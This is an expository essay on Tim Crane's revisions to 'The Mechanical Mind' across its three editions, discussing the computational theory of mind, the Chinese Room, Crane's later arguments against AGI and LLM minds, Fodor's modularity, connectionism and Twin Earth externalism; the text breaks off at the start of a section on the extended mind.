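# How Tim Crane revised "The Mechanical Mind" in its second and third editions

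## What the book asks and what each edition contains

*The Mechanical Mind* introduces the philosophy of mind to readers who know no philosophy. Penguin published it in 1995, and Routledge published a second edition in 2003 and a third in 2016. Its author, Tim Crane, is a British philosopher who taught at University College London and then at Cambridge before moving to Central European University in 2017. In his other work he defends a non-physicalist account of the mind and the thesis that every mental state is about something.

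The book's main question is how a mere mechanism could think about the world. In *The mechanical world picture*, the section that opens the 2016 edition, Crane starts from an ordinary belief, that President Nixon visited China. The belief is about a man and a country. It is also a state of somebody's mind, and it is not obvious how a state of anything can be about a country thousands of miles away. Similarly, a hope for rain is about rain, whether or not any falls. Crane calls this feature of mental states mental representation. Philosophers also call it intentionality, a word that has nothing special to do with acting on purpose.

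In its blurb for Crane's *The Mechanical Mind*, Penguin asked what it takes for one thing to represent another, and Crane asks nearly the same question on the first page of the 2016 edition. The question applies to pictures and words as well as minds. It is ancient, but Crane thinks that linguistics, psychology and artificial intelligence have raised it in a new way, because nobody can fully answer whether a computer could think, or whether there could be a science of thought, without some view of what mental representation is.

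### What "mechanical" means

Crane explains the word "mechanical" through its history. Medieval and Renaissance thinkers, following Aristotle, understood the world on the model of a living thing. They thought everything tended towards an end, so a stone fell because its natural place was on the ground, and fire rose because its place was in the heavens. In the seventeenth century Galileo, Descartes and Newton replaced this style of explanation with one in which a stone falls because something causes it to move according to a law that can be written as an equation. These philosophers treated even living things like inorganic ones, and Descartes held that animals are machines with no mental life.

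Crane uses "mechanical" broadly, for a world of causes that works according to natural laws or regularities. The word once had a narrower meaning, for systems whose parts interact only by contact and deterministically. Physics has refuted the mechanical world picture in that narrower sense, because gravity in Newton's theory apparently acts at a distance and the fundamental physical processes are not deterministic.

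For a long time, life seemed to be an exception to the mechanical view of the world. After James Watson and Francis Crick discovered the structure of DNA in 1953, it seemed that chemistry could in principle explain how organisms reproduce, and that the mind was the one mystery left. Descartes had placed the human mind outside the mechanical world but held that it could affect that world. Later materialists rejected this exception but offered little beyond slogans, such as the physiologist Karl Vogt's remark that the brain secretes thought as the liver secretes bile.

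In 2016, Crane defines the mechanical view of the mind as the view that the mind is a causal mechanism that works in a systematic and regular way and is part of nature, just as organisms with minds are. He draws two commitments from this. The first is that mental states are causes and effects like anything else in nature, so wanting a drink can make a person get up and go to the kitchen. The second is that there are generalisations about how mental states behave, something like laws of psychology, for a science of the mind to discover.

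In *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*, the last chapter of the 2003 edition, Crane states the core of his view more briefly, as the claim that the mind is a causal mechanism whose effects show in how people behave. He finds this overwhelmingly plausible, mainly because people constantly guess what others believe and want, and use those guesses to explain what others do. He argues from this practice that thoughts are inner causes of action.

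### Two stronger claims

The phrase "mechanical mind" easily suggests a computer. According to the computational theory of mind, thinking consists of computation over mental representations. Computation means processing symbols step by step, using rules that a machine can follow. A child computes when adding 47 and 38 on paper by adding seven and eight to get fifteen, writing down the five, carrying the one, and then adding the next column. A reader's notes on the book, jzhao.xyz's *General Computability*, record two conditions on such a procedure. There must always be a definite next step, and the steps must come to an end. The child's sum meets both conditions, and it would come out right even if the child had no idea what numbers are for.

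One can accept the mechanical view and reject the computational theory of mind. A stomach is a causal mechanism that works in a regular way, but nobody thinks it digests food by manipulating symbols. Some readers have nevertheless treated the two ideas as one. The philosopher Derek Browne, reviewing the Penguin edition in NZSM Online's *Under The Microscope*, wrote that the mechanical mind is computational and called the model the orthodox basis of cognitive science. Browne had only the 1995 text, and his summary fairly describes much of what the book discusses, but it does not fit the definition in the later editions. In 2003 Crane listed computation among the things that are "detail" beside the causal view. He also listed the Theory Theory, which holds that we understand other people by applying a tacit theory of how minds work. A rival account holds that we imagine ourselves in their place.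 Crane left several of these disputes open and thought that doing so did not weaken the mechanical view.

The other stronger claim concerns reduction. A reductive explanation here means one that explains something mental wholly in non-mental terms. The usual model is the chemical explanation of water as H2O. Once a chemist has described the molecules, there is nothing more to being water. Similarly, a reductive explanation of a headache would describe it wholly as the activity of nerve cells, and one of a belief about China might try to explain it wholly by causal links between China and the believer's brain.

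Reductionism about the sciences is a much stronger claim. Its defenders hold that the contents of every other science could be derived from physics, given some "bridge" principles connecting physical concepts with those of the other sciences. In *The mechanical world picture* Crane calls this very implausible. Few sciences have been reduced to physics in this way, and science seems to him to be getting more diverse. A mechanical explanation of the mind only needs to be a causal explanation in terms of some science, which could be psychology.

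Physicalism is the view that mental states are physical states or that the physical facts fix them. Crane finds the second version more reasonable, and illustrates it by saying that God, in creating the world, would have had to create only its physical nature, and everything else would have followed. But he says the book is not about physicalism, because that view does not answer his question. Someone could be certain that the physical facts fix every belief and still have no idea how a belief can be about China. The mechanical view is also not necessarily physicalist, as Crane noted in 2003, so an argument against physicalism may not affect it.

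These subtractions may leave it unclear how much the mechanical view still claims. In *What is the mechanical world picture?*, which discusses Crane's account, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that the picture has always been clearer about what it rejects, Aristotle's inner natures and natural ends, than about what it affirms. He quotes the philosopher of science David Hull, for whom a mechanistic explanation in the weak sense is one without final causes or vital forces, a standard all present-day science meets. If Crane meant only this, his view would be hard to dispute because it would claim very little. But he is also committed to laws of psychology, and a critic would do better to start there than with the bare claim that mental states have effects.

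Feser also finds in Crane's contrast between organic and mechanical pictures the idea that mechanists explain a thing's behaviour by outside factors and never by a principle within it. The historian E. J. Dijksterhuis had considered and rejected this idea. Inertia is a problem for it, since a moving body keeps moving with nothing outside pushing it. The objection applies to Crane's remark at one point that, on the mechanical picture, everything does what it does because something else causes it. It does not undermine his considered definition, which rests on causes and regularities, because inertial motion is regular.

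Crane sees thought and consciousness as the two obstacles to a mechanical account of the mind. He devotes most of the book to thought and the final chapter to consciousness, though he doubts that anyone can neatly separate the two.

### The three editions

The first edition of *The Mechanical Mind* (1995) appeared in London and New York in Penguin's philosophy series and had 221 pages. Routledge published the second edition in hardback on 24 April 2003, at 259 pages. The third edition went on sale on 30 November 2015 but carries the date 2016. WorldCat dates it 2016, while Crane's present university dates it 2015 and lists it at 206 pages. Booksellers still sell the third edition, and there is no sign of a fourth.

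The contents list for the second edition of Crane's *The Mechanical Mind* (2003) has an introduction and six chapters. Routledge's page for the third edition lists thirteen chapters, which must be much shorter on average. The table matches the chapters of the two editions by heading.

| 2003 edition | 2016 edition | New, according to the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction: the mechanical mind | 1. Introducing the mechanical mind | |
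| 1. The puzzle of representation | 2. The puzzle of representation<br>3. Mental representation | |
| 2. Understanding thinkers and their thoughts | 4. Understanding thinkers and their thoughts<br>5. Common-sense psychology and science | |
| 3. Computers and thought | 6. Computation and representation<br>7. Can a computer think? | |
| 4. The mechanisms of thought | 8. Mechanisms of thought | Section on modularity (2003) |
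| 5. Explaining mental representation | 9. Explaining mental representation<br>10. The mechanical mind and its biological basis<br>12. A non-reductive approach | |
| No counterpart | 11. The extent of the mind | Whole chapter (2016) |
| 6. Consciousness and the mechanical mind | 13. Consciousness and the mechanical mind | Whole chapter (2003) |
| Glossary, chronology, further reading | Glossary, chronology, further reading | Glossary (2003); fuller reading guide (2016) |

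Most of the pairings are secure. "Mental representation" and "Common-sense psychology" were section headings in 2003 before they appeared in chapter titles, and the old chapter on computers closed with a section on whether a computer can think. Crane tells readers of the 2016 edition that he will return to reductionism and physicalism in chapters 4 and 12, which supports two more pairings. In 2003, chapter 2 opened with the mind–body problem, the puzzle of how a piece of matter like the brain could be the source of consciousness, and a section called "Against reduction and definition" came near the end of chapter 5. The 2016 chapter on the mind's biological basis is the hardest to match with certainty. Its most likely sources are the sections on biological function and evolution in the old chapter 5, but it may also draw on the old chapter 4, which had a section on "brainy" computers.

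The section added in 2003 covers modularity, the idea that parts of the mind are specialised systems with little access to the rest of what a person knows. The chapter added in 2016 deals with the thinker's body and surroundings. It covers topics including externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, and the extended mind, the view that things outside the body, such as a notebook, can be part of someone's mind. Routledge also promises a stronger emphasis throughout the book on the bodily and environmental context of thought, and says the chapters were reorganised to make the book easier to read.

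Those reasons come from the publisher. Crane wrote a preface for each edition, and the 2003 volume prints the first two together, but none of the three is freely available online. Only the first two sections of chapter 1 of the 2016 edition can be read there. For the rest of that edition, the public evidence consists of the chapter titles and Routledge's description. The last chapter of the 2003 edition is available in full.

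Routledge described both later editions as "fully revised and updated", which is probably too strong for the opening of the 2016 one. Crane writes there that life was a great mystery for the mechanical world picture "until the middle of this century", and that the work that solved it culminated in the discovery of 1953. The phrase "this century" would have been correct in 1995 but was already out of date in 2003, so it very likely comes from the Penguin edition and was left unchanged in both revisions. A few paragraphs later, he attributes the idea that the mind is really just matter to the philosophy of "the last forty years". U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart published the papers that made this idea influential in the late 1950s, which also fits a 1995 book much better than a 2016 one.

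Other sentences in the same few pages must be later. The promise to discuss consciousness in a final chapter can hardly predate 2003, when Crane added that chapter, and the reference to a chapter 12 makes sense only in the 2016 edition. He seems to have kept the old introduction and added sentences where the plan of the book had changed. A comparison with the Penguin text would show whether he did. The definition of the mechanical view may well date from 1995 too, since it sits among the older sentences.

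## Whether a computer could think

Crane discusses computers in the third chapter of the 2003 edition. He begins with functions and algorithms, moves on to Turing machines and a thought experiment called the Chinese Room, and asks only at the end whether a computer can think. Much of his answer depends on what a computer does.

### What a computer does

In mathematics, a function pairs each input with one output, as doubling pairs 4 with 8. An algorithm is a procedure for finding the output, such as column addition. According to the notes on jzhao.xyz, Crane defines a computer as a device that processes representations systematically. A computer therefore needs both an algorithm and symbols that stand for the inputs and outputs.

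The mathematician Alan Turing described a very simple device of this kind in 1936. At the time, "computer" meant a person who did calculations for a living, according to the handbook chapter *Philosophy of AI* (2025). Turing's machine has an endless tape of squares and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time and can move one square left or right. The machine is always in one of a limited number of internal states, and its "machine table" lists what to do for each combination of state and symbol.

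A machine that adds one to a number needs only a tiny table. Suppose a row of three strokes stands for three, and the head starts at the left end of the row. The head moves one square to the right whenever it reads a stroke. When it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and stops, leaving a row of four. The table contains no reference to numbers. The strokes stand for numbers only because people use them that way. The same is true of modern machines, in which the string 1010110 can stand for the letter V, the number 86 or a shade of grey.

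Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can run any algorithm written on its tape. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a systematic procedure can compute.

### Fitting a function and computing it

Crane distinguishes computing a function from instantiating it. A planet's orbit fits an equation that gives its position for any date. An astronomer who works out the equation on paper computes that function, because she follows rules to turn numerals that stand for a date into numerals that stand for a position. The planet "instantiates" the function without computing it, because nothing in the planet stands for the date.

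This distinction also applies to people. If a machine table correctly predicted everything a certain person would say and do, then by Crane's reasoning, as jzhao.xyz reports it, the table would show only that the person instantiates a function. Whether the person computes that function, and so whether thinkers are computers, would remain open. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) makes the same point with a hurricane, which a computer can model although the hurricane is not a computational system.

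The conclusion does not follow from the Church–Turing thesis, though some people argue for it that way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI for consciousness, explains why. The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a systematic procedure can compute, which leaves open whether the brain follows any such procedure. A stronger and more controversial thesis is that a Turing machine could in principle simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy. Even this would not establish the conclusion, since it applies to planets as much as to brains.

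Crane's distinction assumes that computing requires representations, and some philosophers deny this. According to *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), a post on a philosophy blog, almost any standard example of a computer can be defined without them, since a computer can put meaningless strings of letters into alphabetical order. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) defends the opposite view, that a thing computes only if its states have meaning. Crane's point about the planet probably holds either way, because a planet has no strings to sort or table to follow. The alphabetising example may even help him, because if a machine can compute with meaningless strings, computing alone does not give a machine thoughts about anything.

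### Dreyfus and know-how

The argument so far shows only that a computer model of a person would not prove that people are computers, but they still might be. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) calls the view that cognition just is computation "strong computationalism". On this view, the same mind could run on neurons or silicon chips. If this view is right, a machine that ran the right program would think.

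The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that thinking requires know-how, a practical skill that nobody can reduce to rules and representations. Crane sums up part of the argument in what he admits is close to a caricature. When you do an everyday task such as going to a restaurant, you can say only in the vaguest way which rules you are following and which symbols you are manipulating.

Crane reports the reply that this objection misses the point. The computational theory is meant to explain why one thought leads systematically to another, and its defenders never expected people to be able to observe the underlying processes by introspection. Similarly, fluent speakers of English follow rules of word order that they could not state.

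Crane was not wholly satisfied with such replies. Defenders of the mechanical view of the mind themselves begin with common-sense observations about how minds strike us, so it would be disingenuous of them to claim no interest in them. The reply also answers only the part of Dreyfus's case that rests on introspection. Dreyfus might still be right that no set of rules could capture what a diner knows. Programmers once tried to write such knowledge down explicitly, but most AI systems now learn from examples, through networks of simple linked units. That weakens Dreyfus's objection as a prediction about what machines can do, but it does not settle whether they think, because a learned network running on a computer still performs computations.

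### The Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle published his Chinese room thought experiment in 1980 to argue against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has a mind.

Searle imagines himself in a closed room with a large rule book. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He looks up the shapes in the book, follows its instructions and passes out other shapes. To the people outside, his answers look like those of a competent Chinese speaker. Yet Searle understands no Chinese, and following the book will never teach him any. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

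*Output*, a Times Higher Education review of a book on the debate, gives a shorter version of the argument. Programs consist of syntax, or formal rules for handling symbols. Minds have semantic content, that is, their states mean something. Syntax is not enough for semantics, so programs are not minds. Searle thought better technology would make no difference, because the argument concerns what any digital computer is.

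Defenders of the best-known objection, the systems reply, accept that the man does not understand Chinese. They argue that he is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, book and slips may understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand a word. Defenders can respond that the man would then contain a second mind that understands Chinese without his knowing it.

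The systems reply shows that Searle cannot conclude that the room does not understand just because the man does not, since a whole can have properties that its parts lack. But it gives no reason to think that the room does understand. *Philosophy of AI* likewise asks why the system should have something that the part running the algorithm lacks.

According to the robot reply, the room does not understand Chinese because the words lack a causal connection to the world. A robot with cameras and limbs might have that connection. Whether or not this reply succeeds against Searle, it implies that running a program is not sufficient by itself for understanding.

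Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the thought experiment with one of their own, the luminous room. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In the Churchlands' example, a critic waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that Maxwell was wrong. The critic has produced electromagnetic waves, but at far too low a frequency for anyone to see them. Likewise, a man shuffling slips of paper may be too slow and simple a case to show what symbol processing can do on a larger scale.

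In his final chapter, Crane returns to the luminous room as a reminder that imagination can mislead us about what is possible. The example is a good reason to distrust the intuition that the Chinese Room could not understand. But Maxwell had a detailed theory connecting electromagnetism with the known behaviour of light, and the computationalist would need a similar theory connecting symbol processing with meaning.

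### The answer in 2003

Crane finds "no good reason to suppose that something could think simply by being a computer". This is more cautious than Searle's conclusion, because Searle claims to have proved that programs are not sufficient for minds.

The words "simply by being" also limit the claim. Being a liquid is not enough to make something a drink, since petrol is a liquid, but some liquids, such as water, are drinks. Similarly, a computer might think if it also had something else, such as senses, a body or a history of dealing with the world. The conclusion also leaves open whether machines that are not computers could think. Crane regards the mind as a kind of natural machine, so in his broad sense of "machine", some machines already think.

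David Chalmers rejects even the cautious version. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* he proposes a thesis of "computational sufficiency", that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. His defence relies on the difference between a program on paper and one that is running. A running program gives a physical system a definite pattern of causes and effects, and Chalmers thinks minds depend on such patterns. If he is right, Searle's premise about syntax is true of the rule book but does not settle what happens when somebody follows it.

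### The 2016 chapter

The 2016 chapter "Can a computer think?" is not freely available, even as an abstract, so it remains unknown whether Crane discusses machine learning or deep neural networks there, or whether he changed his answer. The publisher's summary of what is new in the third edition doesn't mention AI, but this is not evidence either way. The book came out before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so readers have to look to his later work for his view of language models.

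### Crane on AI since 2016

Crane reviewed Brian Cantwell Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* for the Times Literary Supplement in *Computers don't give a damn* (2020). The review's subtitle refers to the "improbability" of genuine thinking machines, which is a weaker claim than impossibility. Newspaper editors often write such titles, so the word may not be Crane's own.

His later talks go further and address artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to apply intelligence to an unlimited range of problems, as people do. In an undated talk in Munich, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Possible?*, Crane outlined an argument that AGI is not possible so long as AI remains computational. In a 2025 talk in Prague, *The Myth of Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that this follows from the nature of computation, together with the fact that intelligence is not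 a concept a theory can use.

Crane gives more of the reasoning in the slides of a 2024 talk in Vienna, *What can philosophy tell us?* AI has succeeded at tasks that have goals, such as winning at Go, recognising a face or responding to a prompt. Without a goal, nothing would count as success or failure, so nobody could train a machine. Crane then asks what the goal of general intelligence is. He says no one in AI has any idea, and suggests that this may be because the question is a bad one.

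An answer was already available in a well-known definition of intelligence, quoted in *Philosophy of AI*, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On this definition, general intelligence has no special goal of its own, and a machine has more of it the more goals it can achieve. Crane could reply that somebody still has to decide which environments count and how much, and that no fact about intelligence settles this. That is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't show that a machine with very broad abilities is impossible.

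Inferring what is possible from how a system is trained is also doubtful. Developers first train a language model for the narrow goal of predicting the next piece of text, yet it acquires abilities in translation, programming and mathematics that nobody specified individually. Crane's slides list ChatGPT with the chess computer Deep Blue as a special-purpose machine. But "responding to a prompt" is such a broad purpose that readers can infer little from the label about what the system can do.

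In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist William Rapaport responds to two authors who hold that nobody can perfectly model the human brain. He argues that they have shown only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that AGI may not require a perfect model. Crane's argument does not depend on the brain's complexity, so Rapaport's defence of AGI does not address it.

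### Whether the later claim is stronger

Crane's later claim is stronger in form because he says that something is impossible. In 2003 he said only that there was no good reason to believe something, so a good reason could still turn up.

But Crane could hold either claim without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes whether machines can think at all from whether their intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. A machine might think in a limited way without ever coming near human abilities, or it might match people at every task without thinking.

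The restriction to computational AI resembles the old phrase "simply by being a computer", and it allows for other kinds of artificial minds. A robot with a computer for a brain is the hard case, because the 2003 conclusion leaves open whether it could think, while the talks seem to rule out that it could have general intelligence, at least if that intelligence is supposed to come from its program.

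Part of the later claim also concerns the word "intelligence". In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), Crane says that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. A person who thinks unintelligently is still thinking. He infers that no single scale ranks people, animals and machines, and therefore that there is no such thing as superintelligence. This is an objection to anyone who hopes to discover the hidden nature of intelligence and program it, but it has much less force against a developer who defines AGI by performance on a stated list of tasks.

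In the same interview, Crane accepts Arnold's summary of a separate argument about Claude and ChatGPT. According to this argument, a thing with a mind must have a single point of view, but hundreds of thousands of people may be prompting one underlying model at once, and its answers express many different perspectives. In one person, that would be a sign of a breakdown. The argument works best against the claim that the model as a whole has a mind. Someone could instead claim that a single conversation has one, since it has its own context and is often fairly consistent, and Crane would need a further reason to reject that.

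Crane's most recent statement, *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?* (2026), replies to the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Both doubt that today's language models are candidates for sentience, but Birch takes seriously the possibility that future AI could be sentient. Crane objects that Birch does not distinguish the idea of an artificial mind from computational AI, or adequately distinguish a simulation from a replica. The planet example illustrates the second distinction, since a simulation of a planet's orbit is not another planet. Crane also says that Birch begs the question by appealing to computational functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of carrying out the right computations. Although *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes this as probably the dominant view among computer scientists, its popularity does not resolve Crane's objection.

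The simplest recent argument on the other side is based on behaviour. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes people who believe that language models have passed the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a questioner cannot tell it from a person. They infer that the models show signs of intelligence or thinking. This inference conflicts with Crane's premise that a thing's inner organisation, particularly whether it has a single point of view, can disqualify it from thinking however well it talks. Others accept that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, which is the position closest to Crane's.

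Since the 1980s, Rapaport has challenged a deeper premise by arguing that syntax can be enough for semantics, because a mind understands a word by connecting it with other symbols in the mind, including those its senses produce. Language models contain many such connections between words. If Rapaport is right about understanding, the man in the Chinese Room is a poor guide to what a sufficiently rich system of symbols could understand, and there would be a good reason of the kind Crane could not find in 2003.

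## Mental architecture, the body and the environment

The computational theory of mind leaves open what mental representations are like. Crane took up that question in the fourth chapter of the 2003 edition, "The mechanisms of thought". Much of the chapter deals with the ideas of the American philosopher Jerry Fodor.

### The language of thought

Fodor proposed in 1975 that people think in an inner system of symbols with its own grammar, called the language of thought or Mentalese. *The Language of Thought* (Crane 1990) explained that, on this hypothesis, anyone who believes, wants or hopes something has a sentence with that content "written" in the head. Its defenders mean this literally. The sentence need not look like English, and a surgeon would not see it, just as nobody can see the letters of a word stored on a computer's memory chip. But it must have a meaning and parts in a definite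 arrangement.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor first argued that the only plausible psychological models of the time presupposed representations of this kind. That argument would hold only until someone produced a plausible rival model. His later arguments start from features of thought that Mentalese would explain, such as productivity, our ability to think any number of new thoughts.

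Another is systematicity, which Crane illustrates in the last chapter of the 2003 edition. Someone who believes that Anthony loves Cleopatra already has everything they need to think that Cleopatra loves Anthony, even if they don't believe it.

This needs explaining because a mind could have worked differently. A tourist who has memorised "the dog bit the man" as a string of sounds may not know how to say that the man bit the dog. Someone who knows the words and the grammar can say both. Fodor's explanation is that thinkers are like the second speaker. If the thought that Anthony loves Cleopatra consists of one symbol for him, one for her and one for loving, the same symbols in a different order make the thought that Cleopatra loves Anthony.

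The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it is strong only if the rival explanations are weak. Mentalese explains how thoughts with shared parts are related, but it leaves open the large question of what makes a symbol in the head stand for Cleopatra. In 2003 Crane concluded that the hypothesis takes mental representation for granted.

### Modularity

In 2003, Crane added a section to this chapter with the same title as Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). In that book, Fodor defended a version of "faculty psychology", the old view that mental life depends on many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism, and argued that some of these mechanisms are modules.

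A module typically deals with one kind of input, such as speech or light, and works quickly and automatically. Its most important feature is that it is "informationally encapsulated", in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, meaning that it cannot draw on most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in small fins, which point inwards on one line and outwards on the other. One line looks longer, even after you have measured both and are certain that they are equal. On Fodor's account, the visual system has no access to what you learned by measuring.

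Fodor thought that the senses and language were modular in this way but that the "central systems", which form beliefs and make decisions, were not. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, describes the two features that Fodor thought set central systems apart. One is that anything a person knows may be relevant to anything else. A juror who knows about tides may realise that the defendant could not have crossed the beach at noon. The other is that we judge a belief partly by how it fits with all our other beliefs, for instance by whether it makes the whole set simpler.

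Fodor found this hard to reconcile with computation. A computer responds to the parts of a symbol and their arrangement, which are local properties in the way that a word's spelling depends only on the word itself. But the sentence expressing a hypothesis doesn't show how simple the hypothesis is, because the same hypothesis may simplify one person's beliefs and complicate another's. To judge its simplicity, a computer would apparently have to check the hypothesis against everything it had stored. Fodor therefore concluded that computational psychology had a real chance of explaining only the modular part of the mind. He proposed a "First Law" that the more global a mental process is, the less chance anyone has of understanding it.

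Fodor argued for this limit on the computational theory even though he was the theory's best-known defender. If he was right, nobody knows how to describe the juror's reasoning as a computation, but the reasoning is still a series of causes and effects, so the limit doesn't apply to the mechanical view of the mind.

Fodor appeals to simplicity as part of being rational, but Wilson objects that a standard of good reasoning does not show how people actually reason, and that people with limited time may only approximate it. He also objects that Fodor argued largely from an analogy with scientific confirmation and not from experiments on reasoning or decision-making. Finally, Wilson denies that computation is local in the way Fodor needed. A computer that has stored "A" and "if A then B" will produce "B" only if it belongs to a system with a rule for drawing that inference, so whether a shape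 works as a symbol depends on the system around it. Fodor can easily accommodate this last objection, since a fixed rule of inference is far less to consult than a person's whole stock of beliefs. The objection about evidence is more serious. Fodor's pessimism also looks like a poor forecast about machines now that language models can bring almost any subject to bear on a question, though they may not reason as people do.

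Evolutionary psychologists, by contrast, extended modularity to most or all of the mind. In 2000 Fodor attacked this programme, particularly Steven Pinker's popular version of it. Pinker replied in *So How Does the Mind Work* that by "computation" he had meant a generic "mechanical rationality", not what a commercial digital computer does. This makes the computational theory easier to defend but less specific. The more generic the notion of computation, the closer the theory comes to the mechanical view, which Crane carefully distinguished from it.

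### Connectionism

In a classical model, thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in a critique of connectionism, trace classical models to the structure of Turing machines and their successors, though classical theorists are not committed to the details of those machines. Connectionists model thought with a network of simple linked units. The philosopher Corbí describes the network's basic states as patterns of connection and activation over those units.

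A classical program could store a rule about when to carry an umbrella as a line of symbols, "IF raining AND going out, THEN take umbrella". The machine would search its memory for "raining" and "going out" and, if it found both, write "take umbrella".

A network could follow the same rule with three units. One switches on when it is raining and another when you are going out. Each has a connection of strength 0.6 to a third unit, which stands for taking the umbrella and switches on only when its total input is more than 1. Rain alone supplies 0.6, which is too little, but rain and going out together supply 1.2. The network behaves as the rule requires, although it contains no sentence stating the rule. If both strengths are raised to 1.1, either input is enough, and the network follows a different rule. Training a network consists of many small adjustments of this kind. In larger networks,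 a single unit often doesn't stand for anything as definite as rain, and only a pattern across many units represents something.

Systematicity is the main difficulty. A network might have a pattern of activity that represents Anthony's loving Cleopatra but none that represents Cleopatra's loving Anthony. Designers can build networks whose patterns have parts that can be recombined, but Fodor's side replies that such a network is only a classical system built from unusual materials. *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* identifies the central question of the debate as whether connectionists can explain systematicity without simply implementing a classical architecture.

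The reply is less decisive than it looks, because symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. A grammar could allow the symbol for Anthony before "loves" but not after it. A classical theorist has to assume that the grammar of thought has no such restriction, and a connectionist can make a similar assumption about how training shapes a network.

In 2003 Crane thought too little was known to justify anything but "a cautious open mind", and he allowed that the mind might combine both architectures. His caution was reasonable at the time and required him to give up little, since a network of linked units is as much a causal mechanism as a machine that reads symbols. The title of the corresponding 2016 chapter does not show whether he had come to prefer one architecture.

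### Externalism and Twin Earth

All these theories describe what goes on inside a thinker. The chapter Crane added in 2016, "The extent of the mind", covers externalism, the extended mind and the embodied mind. People often discuss these three views together, but someone can accept one and reject the others.

Externalism is a claim about what determines the content of a thought. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the most famous argument for it in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the clear, tasteless liquid in its lakes and rivers is made of something he called XYZ instead of H2O. Oscar lives on Earth, and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth. Neither knows any chemistry. Both say "water" when they are thirsty, but Oscar is talking about H2O and his twin about XYZ. If they are thinking about different things while everything inside them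 is the same, then what is inside them does not determine what they think.

The case is persuasive because people seem to use "water" for a particular substance, whatever its nature turns out to be. If Oscar travelled to Twin Earth, pointed at a lake and said "that's water", a chemist could tell him he was wrong, even though the lake looked like water to him.

In *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* (2003), the philosopher Katalin Farkas presents the main objection as a dilemma. If Oscar thinks of water as H2O and his twin thinks of it as XYZ, their thoughts differ, but their minds also differ internally. If composition plays no part in how either thinks of the liquid, there is no reason to say that they have different concepts. An externalist will answer that both twins think of water as "whatever this stuff is", which picks out different stuff on each planet. An internalist can accept that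 and say that this shared way of thinking is the content of the thought, and that the planet determines which stuff the thought picks out.

Crane's own reply is of this second kind. The text of the 2016 chapter is not freely available, but he had defended internalism in an earlier book, *Elements of Mind* (2001), and Andrés Balsera (2010), in *Una discusión de la estrategia de Tim Crane contra el argumento*, a critical article in Spanish, sets out his reasoning in detail. He reconstructs Putnam's argument as resting on two premises:

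- The content of a thought determines what the thought refers to.
- The twins refer to different things when they say "water".

It follows that their thoughts have different contents, and since the twins are physical duplicates, nothing in their bodies can account for the difference.

Many internalists deny the second premise and say that XYZ is a kind of water too. Crane thinks this only postpones the problem, because an externalist can invent another pair of twins. He denies the first premise instead. Suppose that Alice and Bob, in different cities, each say "it's hot here". They refer to different places, but what they say has something in common, which anyone who understands the sentence grasps, and Crane finds it plausible to call this the content. If so, the same content can refer to different things in different contexts, so the twins may share a thought.

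He adds that internalism accounts better for thoughts about things that do not exist. Someone today may believe that the king of France is bald. No such king exists for the belief to depend on, but the belief is real. Following Bertrand Russell, Crane analyses it as the belief that there is exactly one king of France and that he is bald, which is false but meaningful.

Andrés Balsera objects that Putnam's argument should instead rest on a premise that connects a thought's content with the conditions under which it is true. Crane accepts this connection in the case of the king. But if Alice is in a heatwave and Bob in a snowstorm, her thought is true and his is false, which suggests that their contents differ in at least one respect. *Tim Crane on the Internalism–Externalism Debate* (2004) similarly objects that Crane shows only that the twins share some aspect of content, which externalists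 can largely accept.

Both are good objections to the claim that externalism has been refuted. Crane concluded only that Twin Earth is not an irrefutable argument against internalism, and the example of Alice and Bob supports this weaker claim.

Externalism creates a difficulty for the mechanical view, which requires thoughts to have effects. Oscar and his twin have the same brain states, so their arms and mouths move in the same way. If their thoughts still differ, the difference seems to have no effect on what they do. Similarly, a coin is genuine because of where it was made, but a vending machine responds only to its size and weight. An externalist can reply that what people do includes what they do to the things around them, and that Oscar drinks water while his twin drinks XYZ. The laws of psychology would then have to mention a thinker's surroundings, which Crane's definition of the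 mechanical view allows.

He also knew that philosophers often held both views. In a 2004 review of Vincent Descombes's book *The Mind's Provisions*, he noted that the orthodoxy of the previous twenty years strongly opposed the idea that all states of mind are independent of the thinker's surroundings. Many who accepted this orthodoxy still tried to explain the mind in terms of representation and causation.

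### Otto's notebook

On the externalist view, the water on Earth helps determine what Oscar is thinking about, but it is not part of his mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some things outside a person are part of that person's mind. The philosopher Gertler divides their argument into a part about processing and a more contentious part about beliefs. The part about processing would cover a calculator that somebody always carries and consistently uses.

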